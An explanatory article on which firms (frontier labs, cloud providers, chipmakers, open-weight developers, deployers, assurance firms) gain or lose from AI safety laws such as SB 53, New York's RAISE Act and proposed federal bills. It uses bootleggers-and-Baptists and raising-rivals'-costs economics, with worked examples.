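# Which firms gain from AI safety regulation: how to tell for labs, clouds, chipmakers and others

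## Background: bootleggers, Baptists and the layers of the AI industry

AI safety regulation requires companies to test, document, secure or restrict AI systems to prevent serious harm. These laws change what firms must spend and what they can sell, usually by different amounts for different firms. The AI industry consists of several kinds of business that buy from, sell to and sometimes compete with each other, so when critics argue, as they often do, that "industry" wants these laws because they shut out competitors, they may be right about some rules and companies and wrong about others. Economists have a well-known theory about who profits from a rule with a moral purpose, called "bootleggers and Baptists", which the American economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983.

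### Yandle's model

The theory grew out of a puzzle Yandle encountered at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body he joined in 1976 to review rules that federal agencies were proposing. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he recounted in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and a few were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

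Yandle's explanation took its name from Sunday closing laws for bars and liquor stores. Baptist churches lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competitors every Sunday. Regulators had reason to be content too, because a uniform closing rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought that regulators, like most people, try to limit their own burdens, such as the work of enforcement and trouble with legislators.

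The two names have since become general terms. A Baptist is a party that supports a rule on moral or public-interest grounds. A bootlegger is a party that gains money or market position from the rule, whatever that party says or believes about the rule's purpose.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle spelled out what each side contributes. Baptists publicly justify the rule and then monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. Bootleggers spend some of their expected profit on politics. In his view, neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough on its own, and the rules that last are those that both groups demand. He also pointed out that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. A ban on Sunday drinking might have suited the Baptists just as well as a ban on Sunday sales, but the bootleggers would not have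 supported it because they wanted to reduce competition without reducing drinking.

The two sides need not meet. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015), from the John Locke Foundation, lists four forms of the alliance that Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam C. Smith, later distinguished. Bootleggers may borrow the Baptists' language, the two groups may pursue the same goal separately, bootleggers may cooperate with Baptist groups by supporting them, or the government may lead a coalition of both. In *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), Boudreaux and Meiners describe the combination as often unintentional. One of their examples is tobacco, where campaigners who loathed the industry helped produce rules that it profited from.

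A gain also doesn't show that the bootlegger is insincere. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers are "simply in it for the money". That fairly describes people who sell illegal liquor, but a bootlegger who believed that bars should close on Sundays would have made the same profit. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle granted that the call for government licensing by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "may well be altruistic".

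The Sunday story is closer to a parable than a case study. Yandle told it in a few sentences in 1983 and offered no evidence for it. In the volume that Boudreaux and Meiners edited, Richard McKenzie, who taught with Yandle at Clemson University, writes that the story came from talk Yandle had heard in his youth in Georgia.

Arkansas later provided an almost literal case of bootleggers and Baptists. In 2014 its voters decided on a constitutional amendment to allow alcohol sales in all 75 counties, up from about half. Liquor stores in the "wet" counties joined religious leaders in fighting it, according to the Tifton Gazette's *Arkansas vote joins liquor stores, churches to save dry counties* (2014), and the manager of one business in Ozark expected to lose 10 per cent of sales if it passed. A pastor argued that alcohol causes problems for marriages and children, while the retailers' association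 warned of catastrophe for stores near the county lines, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)*. Opponents vastly outspent supporters, with much of the money coming from the wet-county stores, and the amendment failed, as UALR Public Radio's *Arkansas Voters Reject Plan For Statewide Alcohol Sales* (2014) reported. The stores were legal businesses, and bans on alcohol sales protected them because the bans applied only to potential competitors in neighbouring dry counties.

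### Stigler's theory and the word "capture"

Yandle called his theory a footnote to earlier work, especially that of the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He named four ways an industry may want to use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. He expected most industries to prefer entry control to subsidies, since new firms would enter to share any subsidy. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. One limit he saw was that politics gives small firms more weight than the market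 does, so under the US oil import quotas of 1959 the smallest refineries received a quota of 11.4 per cent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

Regulatory capture means that officials make or run regulation to serve private interests at the public's expense. Stigler's article is the usual reference for the idea, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Some definitions don't require the public to lose. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, speaks of capture when industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The difference matters because a rule can enrich a firm and still be worth having.

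Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised Stigler on this point. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the US requirement that makers of new drugs prove them safe and effective. The requirement may do good on balance, but large established firms can bear its costs far more easily than small innovators. Economists call this kind of advantage "raising rivals' costs".

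### Coal against coal

Stigler wrote mostly about what "the industry" wants. But many rules set one part of an industry against another, as in the classic American case of coal.

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, an air pollutant. From 1971 a federal standard under the Clean Air Act limited new power plants to 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of fuel and let plant owners choose how to comply. Most bought low-sulfur coal rather than install scrubbers, expensive equipment that strips sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. This suited mine owners in the West, where more than three-quarters of the coal contains less than 1 per cent sulfur, but worried those in the Midwest and parts of the East, where coal often contains more than 3 per cent.

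Congress amended the act in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a new standard in 1979. It kept the old ceiling but also required every new coal plant to remove between 70 and 90 per cent of its sulfur dioxide, whichever coal it burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. An owner who must pay for a scrubber anyway has much less reason to pay to haul clean coal across the country. Thomasian (1982), in *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, wrote that the new standard was meant to make high-sulfur coal as attractive to utilities as low-sulfur coal. Yandle recalled that groups with ties to high-sulfur mines celebrated the law, as did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers had no reason to celebrate it.

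If the projections were right, the high-sulfur mines gained less than the fight suggests. Thomasian expected western mines to ship 127 million tons of coal east in 2000 under the existing rule, compared with 151 million if the 1971 standard returned. Both figures were far above the 22 million tons of 1979. Western coal was cheap because most of it came from surface mines, and mining costs and rail rates mattered more to buyers than sulfur did. So a rule designed to favour one group may still benefit it only a little.

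Whether the standard was good policy was a separate dispute. In a 1980 article, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School argued that it would cost consumers tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than other standards would, according to a summary in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*. Smith and Randle replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) that the two lawyers had criticised an earlier draft. Smith worked at the EPA and Randle used to, though both wrote in a private capacity. They pointed out that the final standard let plants burning low-sulfur coal remove a smaller share of the sulfur, and that the EPA's projections showed lower emissions in every region than under the 1971 standard, with a national fall of 14 per cent by 1995. By then, a federal appeals court had upheld the standard in full.

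The budget office's figures help to separate the two sides of the coalition. Thomasian compared the scrubber standard with an alternative that would have let new plants trade emissions with old ones:

| Projection for the year 2000 | 1971 standard | Scrubber standard | Trading between old and new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide emissions per year | 22.8 million tons | 21 million tons | 21 million tons |
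| Cost per extra ton removed | (baseline) | $2,411 | $550 |
| Western coal shipped east per year | 151 million tons | 127 million tons | 149 million tons |

Emissions trading would have given the Baptists the same total emissions at less than a quarter of the cost per ton. It would also have let western mines keep almost all of the eastern sales they stood to lose. On these numbers, the environmental aim explains why there was a stricter rule, but not why it required a scrubber in every new plant.

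A company can profit from a rule even when the rule imposes costs on it. Yandle cites a 1992 report in the *Wall Street Journal* on Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land to protect the northern spotted owl. Protecting the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million.

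### Who sells what to whom in AI

Discussions of AI regulation often treat the industry as a single group. The R Street Institute, for instance, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together as the firms that dominate generative AI. Some of these companies make money mainly by selling access to their models, while others earn most of their revenue from advertising, retail, software or renting out computers. The industry is easier to understand from the bottom up, starting with the hardware.

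Chipmakers, the best known of which are Nvidia and AMD, design or sell the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. They make their money by selling chips, mostly to companies that run data centres, and they pay contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to produce them.

Cloud companies buy those chips, along with servers, buildings and a lot of electricity, and rent out the computing capacity. Some customers pay by the hour and others sign multi-year contracts. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers.

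Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They mostly sell access to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own or licensed services, for a subscription or a usage-based fee. Computing is the labs' main expense, and independent labs buy most of it from cloud companies.

Open-weight developers need chips and computing, as the labs do, but they publish their models' trained parameters, which the labs keep private. These parameters are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and publishing them lets anyone download and run the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France have all released open-weight models. Because the download is usually free, developers must earn money by running the model for customers who would rather not do so themselves, by selling support and custom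 work, or through another business that benefits from a popular free model. The line between these developers and the labs is not sharp, since one company may publish some models and keep others closed. Both are upstream providers when other businesses build on their general-purpose models.

Downstream deployers are businesses that use someone else's model in their own products or operations, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a software company that sells a research tool for lawyers. Their income comes from their ordinary customers. They either buy access to a closed model, from its developer or from a cloud company that resells it, or rent computing power and run an open-weight model themselves.

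Assurance firms are outside this chain but serve every part of it. They test, audit, certify or insure AI systems, or sell tools that help companies comply with rules. Developers and deployers pay them fees or premiums, although some evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, rely on donations. Assurance firms mainly buy skilled labour, and those that run tests also need computing power and access to the models.

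Each firm's price is thus a cost to another firm in the chain. Stigler wrote that butter producers wish to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. Closed and open-weight models of similar ability are substitutes, like butter and margarine, while chips and models are complements, like butter and bread. Nvidia profits when more developers train more models and has little reason to care whose models they are, whereas a frontier lab wants cheap chips and few rivals. Which firm would be the bootlegger therefore depends on the rule. A law that slowed the release of open-weight models could benefit a lab but reduce its chip supplier's sales. A law that required outside audits would move money from developers to assurance firms, and whether a large lab objected would depend on how much the same audits cost its competitors.

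## State the rule: who must do what, and who is exempt

Which firms gain from a rule depends on details that are seldom clear from its name. Newspapers may describe two bills as AI safety laws when one would make a lab publish a document and the other would forbid it to release a model without the government's permission. So before estimating who profits, it helps to write down the duty, who must perform it, the threshold at which it applies, the exemptions and the penalty. The best source is the legal text, because thresholds and exemptions are usually in the definitions, which press releases tend to omit.

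### Transparency duties in California and New York

American states have mostly regulated frontier AI through transparency. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus on this approach.

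California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Later fine-tuning counts too, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning exceeds the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

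Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments too.

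SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can seek them, and they apply only to large developers, so a lab with a frontier model and no revenue has reporting duties but faces no such fine for neglecting them. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law also lets each company write its own framework and gives the state no power to block a model.

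Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's law, and it has the same two thresholds. It is stricter than California's law on timing and fines. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Definitions can matter as much as these numbers. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm. If hackers stole a lab's parameters and did nothing visible with them, the lab would have had to report the theft under the draft but not in California.

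### Rules with other targets

Testing and licensing rules apply before a model reaches the market. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one such rule in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them. Developers that skipped the programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and a similar figure for its fine, but the daily fine would cost developers far more.

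Liability rules let a company release what it likes but make it pay for any harm that results. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026 included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The cost of such a rule is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on what goes wrong and what courts consider reasonable.

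Other rules apply to businesses that use AI. The EU's AI Act will require companies to assign competent people to oversee any "high-risk" systems they use, such as software for screening job applicants. Colorado has also passed a law on automated decisions of this kind. These laws cover companies based on how they use a system, so a bank could have duties under one without ever having trained a model.

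Audit mandates make a company pay an outsider to check it. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of check for two sizes of company. Both sizes must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue over the past 36 months | more than $50 million | more than $5 billion |
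| AI development spending over the past 36 months | at least $1 billion | at least $10 billion |
| Outside check | yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | also an assessment of whether the framework and its other safeguards are adequate |

A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass the audit but could still fail the assessment of whether its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Only organisations with a government licence could carry out these assessments, so the bill regulates assurance firms as well as labs.

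Rules that limit open weights are seldom labeled as such. The House's July text lists the release of a model's parameters among the changes that may count as a "substantial modification", which can trigger a new disclosure, a modest burden. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would effectively ban open weights, even without mentioning them, because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded.

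Export controls apply to the seller, although they target the foreign buyer. Their thresholds are often based on hardware. The US chip rules of October 2023 used total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for sale to China. The score doesn't depend on the chipmaker's revenue or the buyer's safety record. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

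### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, identifies three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a House discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The third is a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation scheme for advanced models.

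| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | government evaluators working inside the companies | independent verification organisations | independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | the Commerce Secretary | the government, whose approval every release of an advanced model needs | the government, if a model is dangerous |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | yes | yes | yes |

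The first row shows who would get the testing work. MONITOR and FRONTIER would give it to private or nonprofit evaluators, while SAFE would give much of it to public employees. An evaluator that hoped to earn its income from required testing might therefore prefer the weaker bills.

The second row shows what happens when the regulator is slow. A licensing rule keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so a backlog delays every applicant. If the regulator only has the power to block a model, the model can be released unless officials act. Hashim and colleagues write that FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas models under SAFE would have to meet standards set by the government.

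SAFE would also regulate more of what labs do than the other two. Its tests would apply before a company uses a model internally, so a lab could not avoid them by not releasing its best model. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. If those inputs included computing power, a limit on labs would also affect the companies that sell them chips and cloud services.

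Most of that would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes this as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It also promises civil penalties but gives no amounts, so an important line of the form stays blank for now.

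A power to block models can have its own threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government stop a model only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. It would also in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. If so, the clause would partly protect labs, even though it looks like a new burden on them.

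### Whether state law survives

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a "floor" of minimum duties that states may add to, or a "ceiling" that stops states from going further. For a company that already has to comply with several states' laws, whether a bill sets a floor or a ceiling may matter more than anything else in it.

The three December bills all set floors, which is a recent change. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This could cover all three state laws on frontier developers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper. In *Congress Should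 Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into the first FRONTIER Act. According to a congressional statement on Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. The bill also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. By December, Trahan's revised version left stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte was no longer a formal sponsor.

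The Senate had a similar argument over its September draft, which would have overridden state AI laws. In a letter that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked senators for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

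A safety bill that preempts state law can reduce the duties of some companies it appears to regulate. For example, California requires a young lab with a model above 10²⁶ operations and $20 million in annual revenue to publish a report with each new model and to disclose incidents. The June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, as FPF points out, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to "large" developers. The lab might have welcomed the bill because it would have had none of the draft's duties for frontier developers and could have lost its Californian ones too. A company with billions in revenue might also have welcomed it, because the company would have kept similar duties but answered to one government instead of three.

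### How one clause can change who gains

New York has already moved some companies out of its RAISE Act by changing a threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced that test with a revenue threshold of $500 million. A start-up that had spent $200 million on such computing and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but not the second.

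The effect is clearest with competitors. Suppose that three invented companies have each trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | "Large" under SB 53? | "Large" under the July FRONTIER text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail group with a small AI division | $40 billion | $110 billion | $600 million | yes | no |
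| Open-weight start-up | $100 million | $150 million | $2 billion | no | yes |
| Lab with no product yet | none | none | $3 billion | no | no |

SB 53 gives the retail group the heavier duties, because shop sales count as revenue, and the start-up gains an advantage. The July text does the reverse. A lobbyist for either company could support or oppose "AI safety regulation" solely because of this definition. The lab with no product escapes the heavier duties under both laws, because the July text requires a developer to exceed both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold. If exceeding either one were enough, all three companies would count as large.

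There is a reasonable case for counting AI spending, since a company that spends $1 billion on AI in three years is not a small start-up. One supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argued that the test spares smaller innovators. But it also exempts very large companies that spend little on AI, and these may compete with start-ups for the same customers.

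As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to reach a fixed computing threshold, so a rule that binds a handful of labs when it passes may bind their smaller rivals a few years later. Anthropic's draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in SB 53. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

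The July FRONTIER text deals with this by letting the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That protects small companies from becoming subject to the rule, but a developer who finds a way to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations stays exempt until Congress acts. Efficient developers gain from this, and so does anyone who can persuade the department to raise the thresholds.

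### A form for any bill

A bill with several duties needs a separate copy of this form for each duty, since they may apply to different companies. The right-hand column shows the answers for SB 53's duty to have a safety framework.

| Question | Example: the framework duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| What must someone do, or stop doing? | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks |
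| Who must do it? | Large frontier developers |
| What is the threshold, and over what period? | A model above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Do affiliates count? | Yes |
| Who is exempt, openly or in effect? | Developers with lower revenue; companies that only use other firms' models |
| Who sets the standard? | The company, within a list of required topics |
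| Who checks, and who pays for the check? | The attorney general enforces it; the law requires no outside audit |
| Can anyone block a release? | No |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation |
| When does it start? | January 2026 |
| Who can change the threshold? | The legislature; a state department recommends updates each year from 2027 |
| Which other laws does it override? | Local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025 |

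## Work out who gains and who loses

The next step is to estimate how each duty would change a firm's profit compared with what would happen otherwise. The alternative may be no rule at all, or it may be a law that already applies. For a lab that already has to comply with California's law, a similar federal law adds very little.

### How a rule affects profit

The most visible effect is the direct cost of compliance, such as staff time, testing, lawyers and outside auditors. Only spending the law adds counts. If a lab already tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, a law requiring those tests costs it little more than the paperwork, while a competitor that doesn't test has to pay for both the tests and the paperwork.

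Rules can also delay releases. A lab that waits for a test or a permit loses the sales its new model would have made in the meantime. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, suggests that labs may soon need to properly evaluate their most advanced models before releasing them to the public.

A firm whose current product sells well can profit from delay. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must decide whether to approve a new technology and depends on the firms for information about it. Whichever firm has the best version takes the whole market. Newcomers earn nothing without approval, so they want it whenever they would profit, even if the technology harms others, and the regulator has little reason to trust them. The incumbent's advice is more credible because it has existing sales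 to lose, but it recommends approval only if it would win the new market too. Every firm is equally likely to have the best version, so an incumbent would win half the time against one newcomer and a tenth of the time against nine. As the number of competitors grows, the incumbent more often prefers that no firm release the technology.

Callander and Li use FM radio as a historical example. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told American regulators that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulators restricted FM, which delayed it for well over a decade, and RCA was able to profit from it when it arrived. Their model assumes that firms can't prove their claims, so it fits AI less well where outside testers can measure what a system does.

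Some rules create or destroy demand. An audit mandate brings assurance firms customers they would not otherwise have had, and a ban on selling chips to a country removes chipmakers' buyers there. Other rules move existing customers from one supplier to another by making the first more expensive, slower or legally riskier.

A rule can also make something scarce, as protecting the spotted owl did with timber. If a law required AI assessments by licensed organisations and only a few had licences, those few could raise their fees. Labs that had booked assessments early could release on time while others waited.

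Finally, customers may buy more when they trust a product or are sure of their legal position. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models get simpler compliance and greater legal certainty, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Regulation may also help careful firms by reducing the pressure to cut corners. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argues for New York's law on the grounds that labs feel this pressure when competitors skip safety steps and get to market first. Minimum standards would relieve some of it, so a lab could gain from the law and also support it on safety grounds.

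### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the standard model and compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors, hoping to recover the money later. A large firm that uses predatory pricing loses money faster than its small victim. Raising a rival's costs pays immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a firm with higher costs sells less. It may also be cheap. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes competitors but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

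Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms supply whatever is profitable at the market price, and the dominant firm sells to the remaining customers. If the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, which leaves more of the market to the dominant firm. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

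Suppose, for example, that for every $1 increase in price, customers buy 100 fewer units and the small firms supply 300 more. A rule then adds $4 to the small firms' cost of making each unit. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price has to rise by $3 before supply matches demand again. If the rule also adds $2 to the dominant firm's cost per unit, that firm earns an extra $1 on each. But if customers had better alternatives and bought 900 fewer units for every $1 increase, the price would rise by only $1, and the dominant firm would lose $1 per unit.

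Salop and Scheffman also showed that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits, even if it raises every firm's costs equally. This requires barriers to entry, customers with few alternatives, and a rule that raises the cost of producing one more unit by more than it raises the average cost per unit.

*Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which grow with sales. Much of the cost of frontier AI laws is fixed. A safety framework, for example, takes about as much work to write for a thousand customers as for a million. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a competitor that stays in business has no direct reason to raise its prices or sell less. A large lab gains from such a cost only if it drives competitors out, deters new ones or leaves them with less to spend on their models.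 Duties whose cost grows with use, such as checking every customer's identity, fit the traditional theory better.

### A formula and a worked example

These effects can go into one sum:

**Net gain = (sales diverted from rivals × profit margin) + profit from new demand − compliance costs − profit lost to delay**

The margin is the share of each extra dollar of sales left after the cost of serving the customer. For a lab, that cost is mainly computing. New demand is negative if the rule drives customers away and positive if it makes them more willing to buy. Scarcity is a cost to buyers of the scarce input and extra profit for its sellers.

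The following example is hypothetical. A safety law costs every company it covers $10 million a year, regardless of size:

| Hypothetical company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost with a $500 million revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Company just above the line | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | nothing |

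Without a threshold, compliance costs the start-up 2,500 times as much, relative to revenue, as it costs the large lab. The lab may still gain very little from raising its rival's costs in this way. Suppose the lab's margin is 50 per cent. If the start-up closes and all its customers move to the lab, the lab gains $20 million in sales and $10 million in profit, which just covers its own cost of compliance. To come out ahead, the lab needs several such companies to fail, or one that would have become a serious competitor. The value of eliminating a future competitor is hard to estimate but could be far more than the start-up's current sales.

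With the threshold, the start-up pays nothing and the large lab gains no customers from the start-up. The company just above the threshold is worst off, because it pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the large lab and competes with exempt companies below the threshold. A company with revenue of $499 million would have a reason to put off growing.

Few real laws are this simple. Frontier developers below the revenue line still have some duties under SB 53, and in New York they must publish transparency reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that trained its own frontier model would therefore have some compliance costs, but one that built on another company's model would not.

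Now suppose that the law also delays the large lab's next model by 30 days, and that the model would add 10 per cent, or $5 billion a year, to the lab's revenue. The delay would cost the lab about $411 million in sales, or 41 times the cost of the paperwork. At a 50 per cent margin, the lost profit would be about $205 million. To make up for both the lost profit and the paperwork, the lab would have to take about $431 million in sales from its rivals, more than the combined revenue of 21 such start-ups.

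The loss would be smaller if the lab could run the required tests while preparing the release, or if competitors had to wait too, since customers would then have less reason to leave. If only this lab had to wait, a competitor might release a similar model during those 30 days and keep some of the customers permanently. For a large lab, who can delay a release usually matters more than the number of documents required.

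### Published estimates of compliance costs

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 considers the law's costs to the state, such as enforcing its whistleblower protections. The closest estimates of developers' costs are for similar rules.

In an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) article, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots how many hours a frontier company would need to comply with an earlier, heavier version of the RAISE Act, which included regular outside audits. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even at $395 an hour, a market rate for software engineers that AEI uses elsewhere, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million. The $10 million in the example above is therefore generous, at least for a transparency law.

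Chatbots' guesses about compliance work are weak evidence, and official estimates are not much better. The US Commerce Department once proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. It estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 took part. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) reports that trade associations called the department's estimate far too low, while three chatbots gave first-year figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 found large errors in both directions.

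For the EU's AI Act, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of compliance with the total investment in a model:

| Computing used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

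The largest model needs about 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 1.7 times as high. For the smallest model, the estimate assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation costing about €101,000, and €360,000 for documents and quality management. Larger models need longer and more expensive testing, but the cost of documents and quality management stays the same.

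The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time. It based its figures on the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding one under negotiation, rather than the final law. That should push the estimate up, but it also left out sales lost to delay. Its percentages are shares of the investment in a model, so they can't be compared directly with shares of revenue. For a developer with plenty of investment but few customers, even €1 million could be a substantial share of revenue.

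Rules on how businesses use AI cost less per company but apply to many more companies. California's official study of new privacy rules estimated that a risk assessment would take each business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy act had to do one, the first year would cost $354 million. Changes to automated decision-making would take programmers another 240 to 360 hours per business, costing about $22,000 to $33,000. AEI thinks these rates are too low for small businesses that must hire outside specialists.

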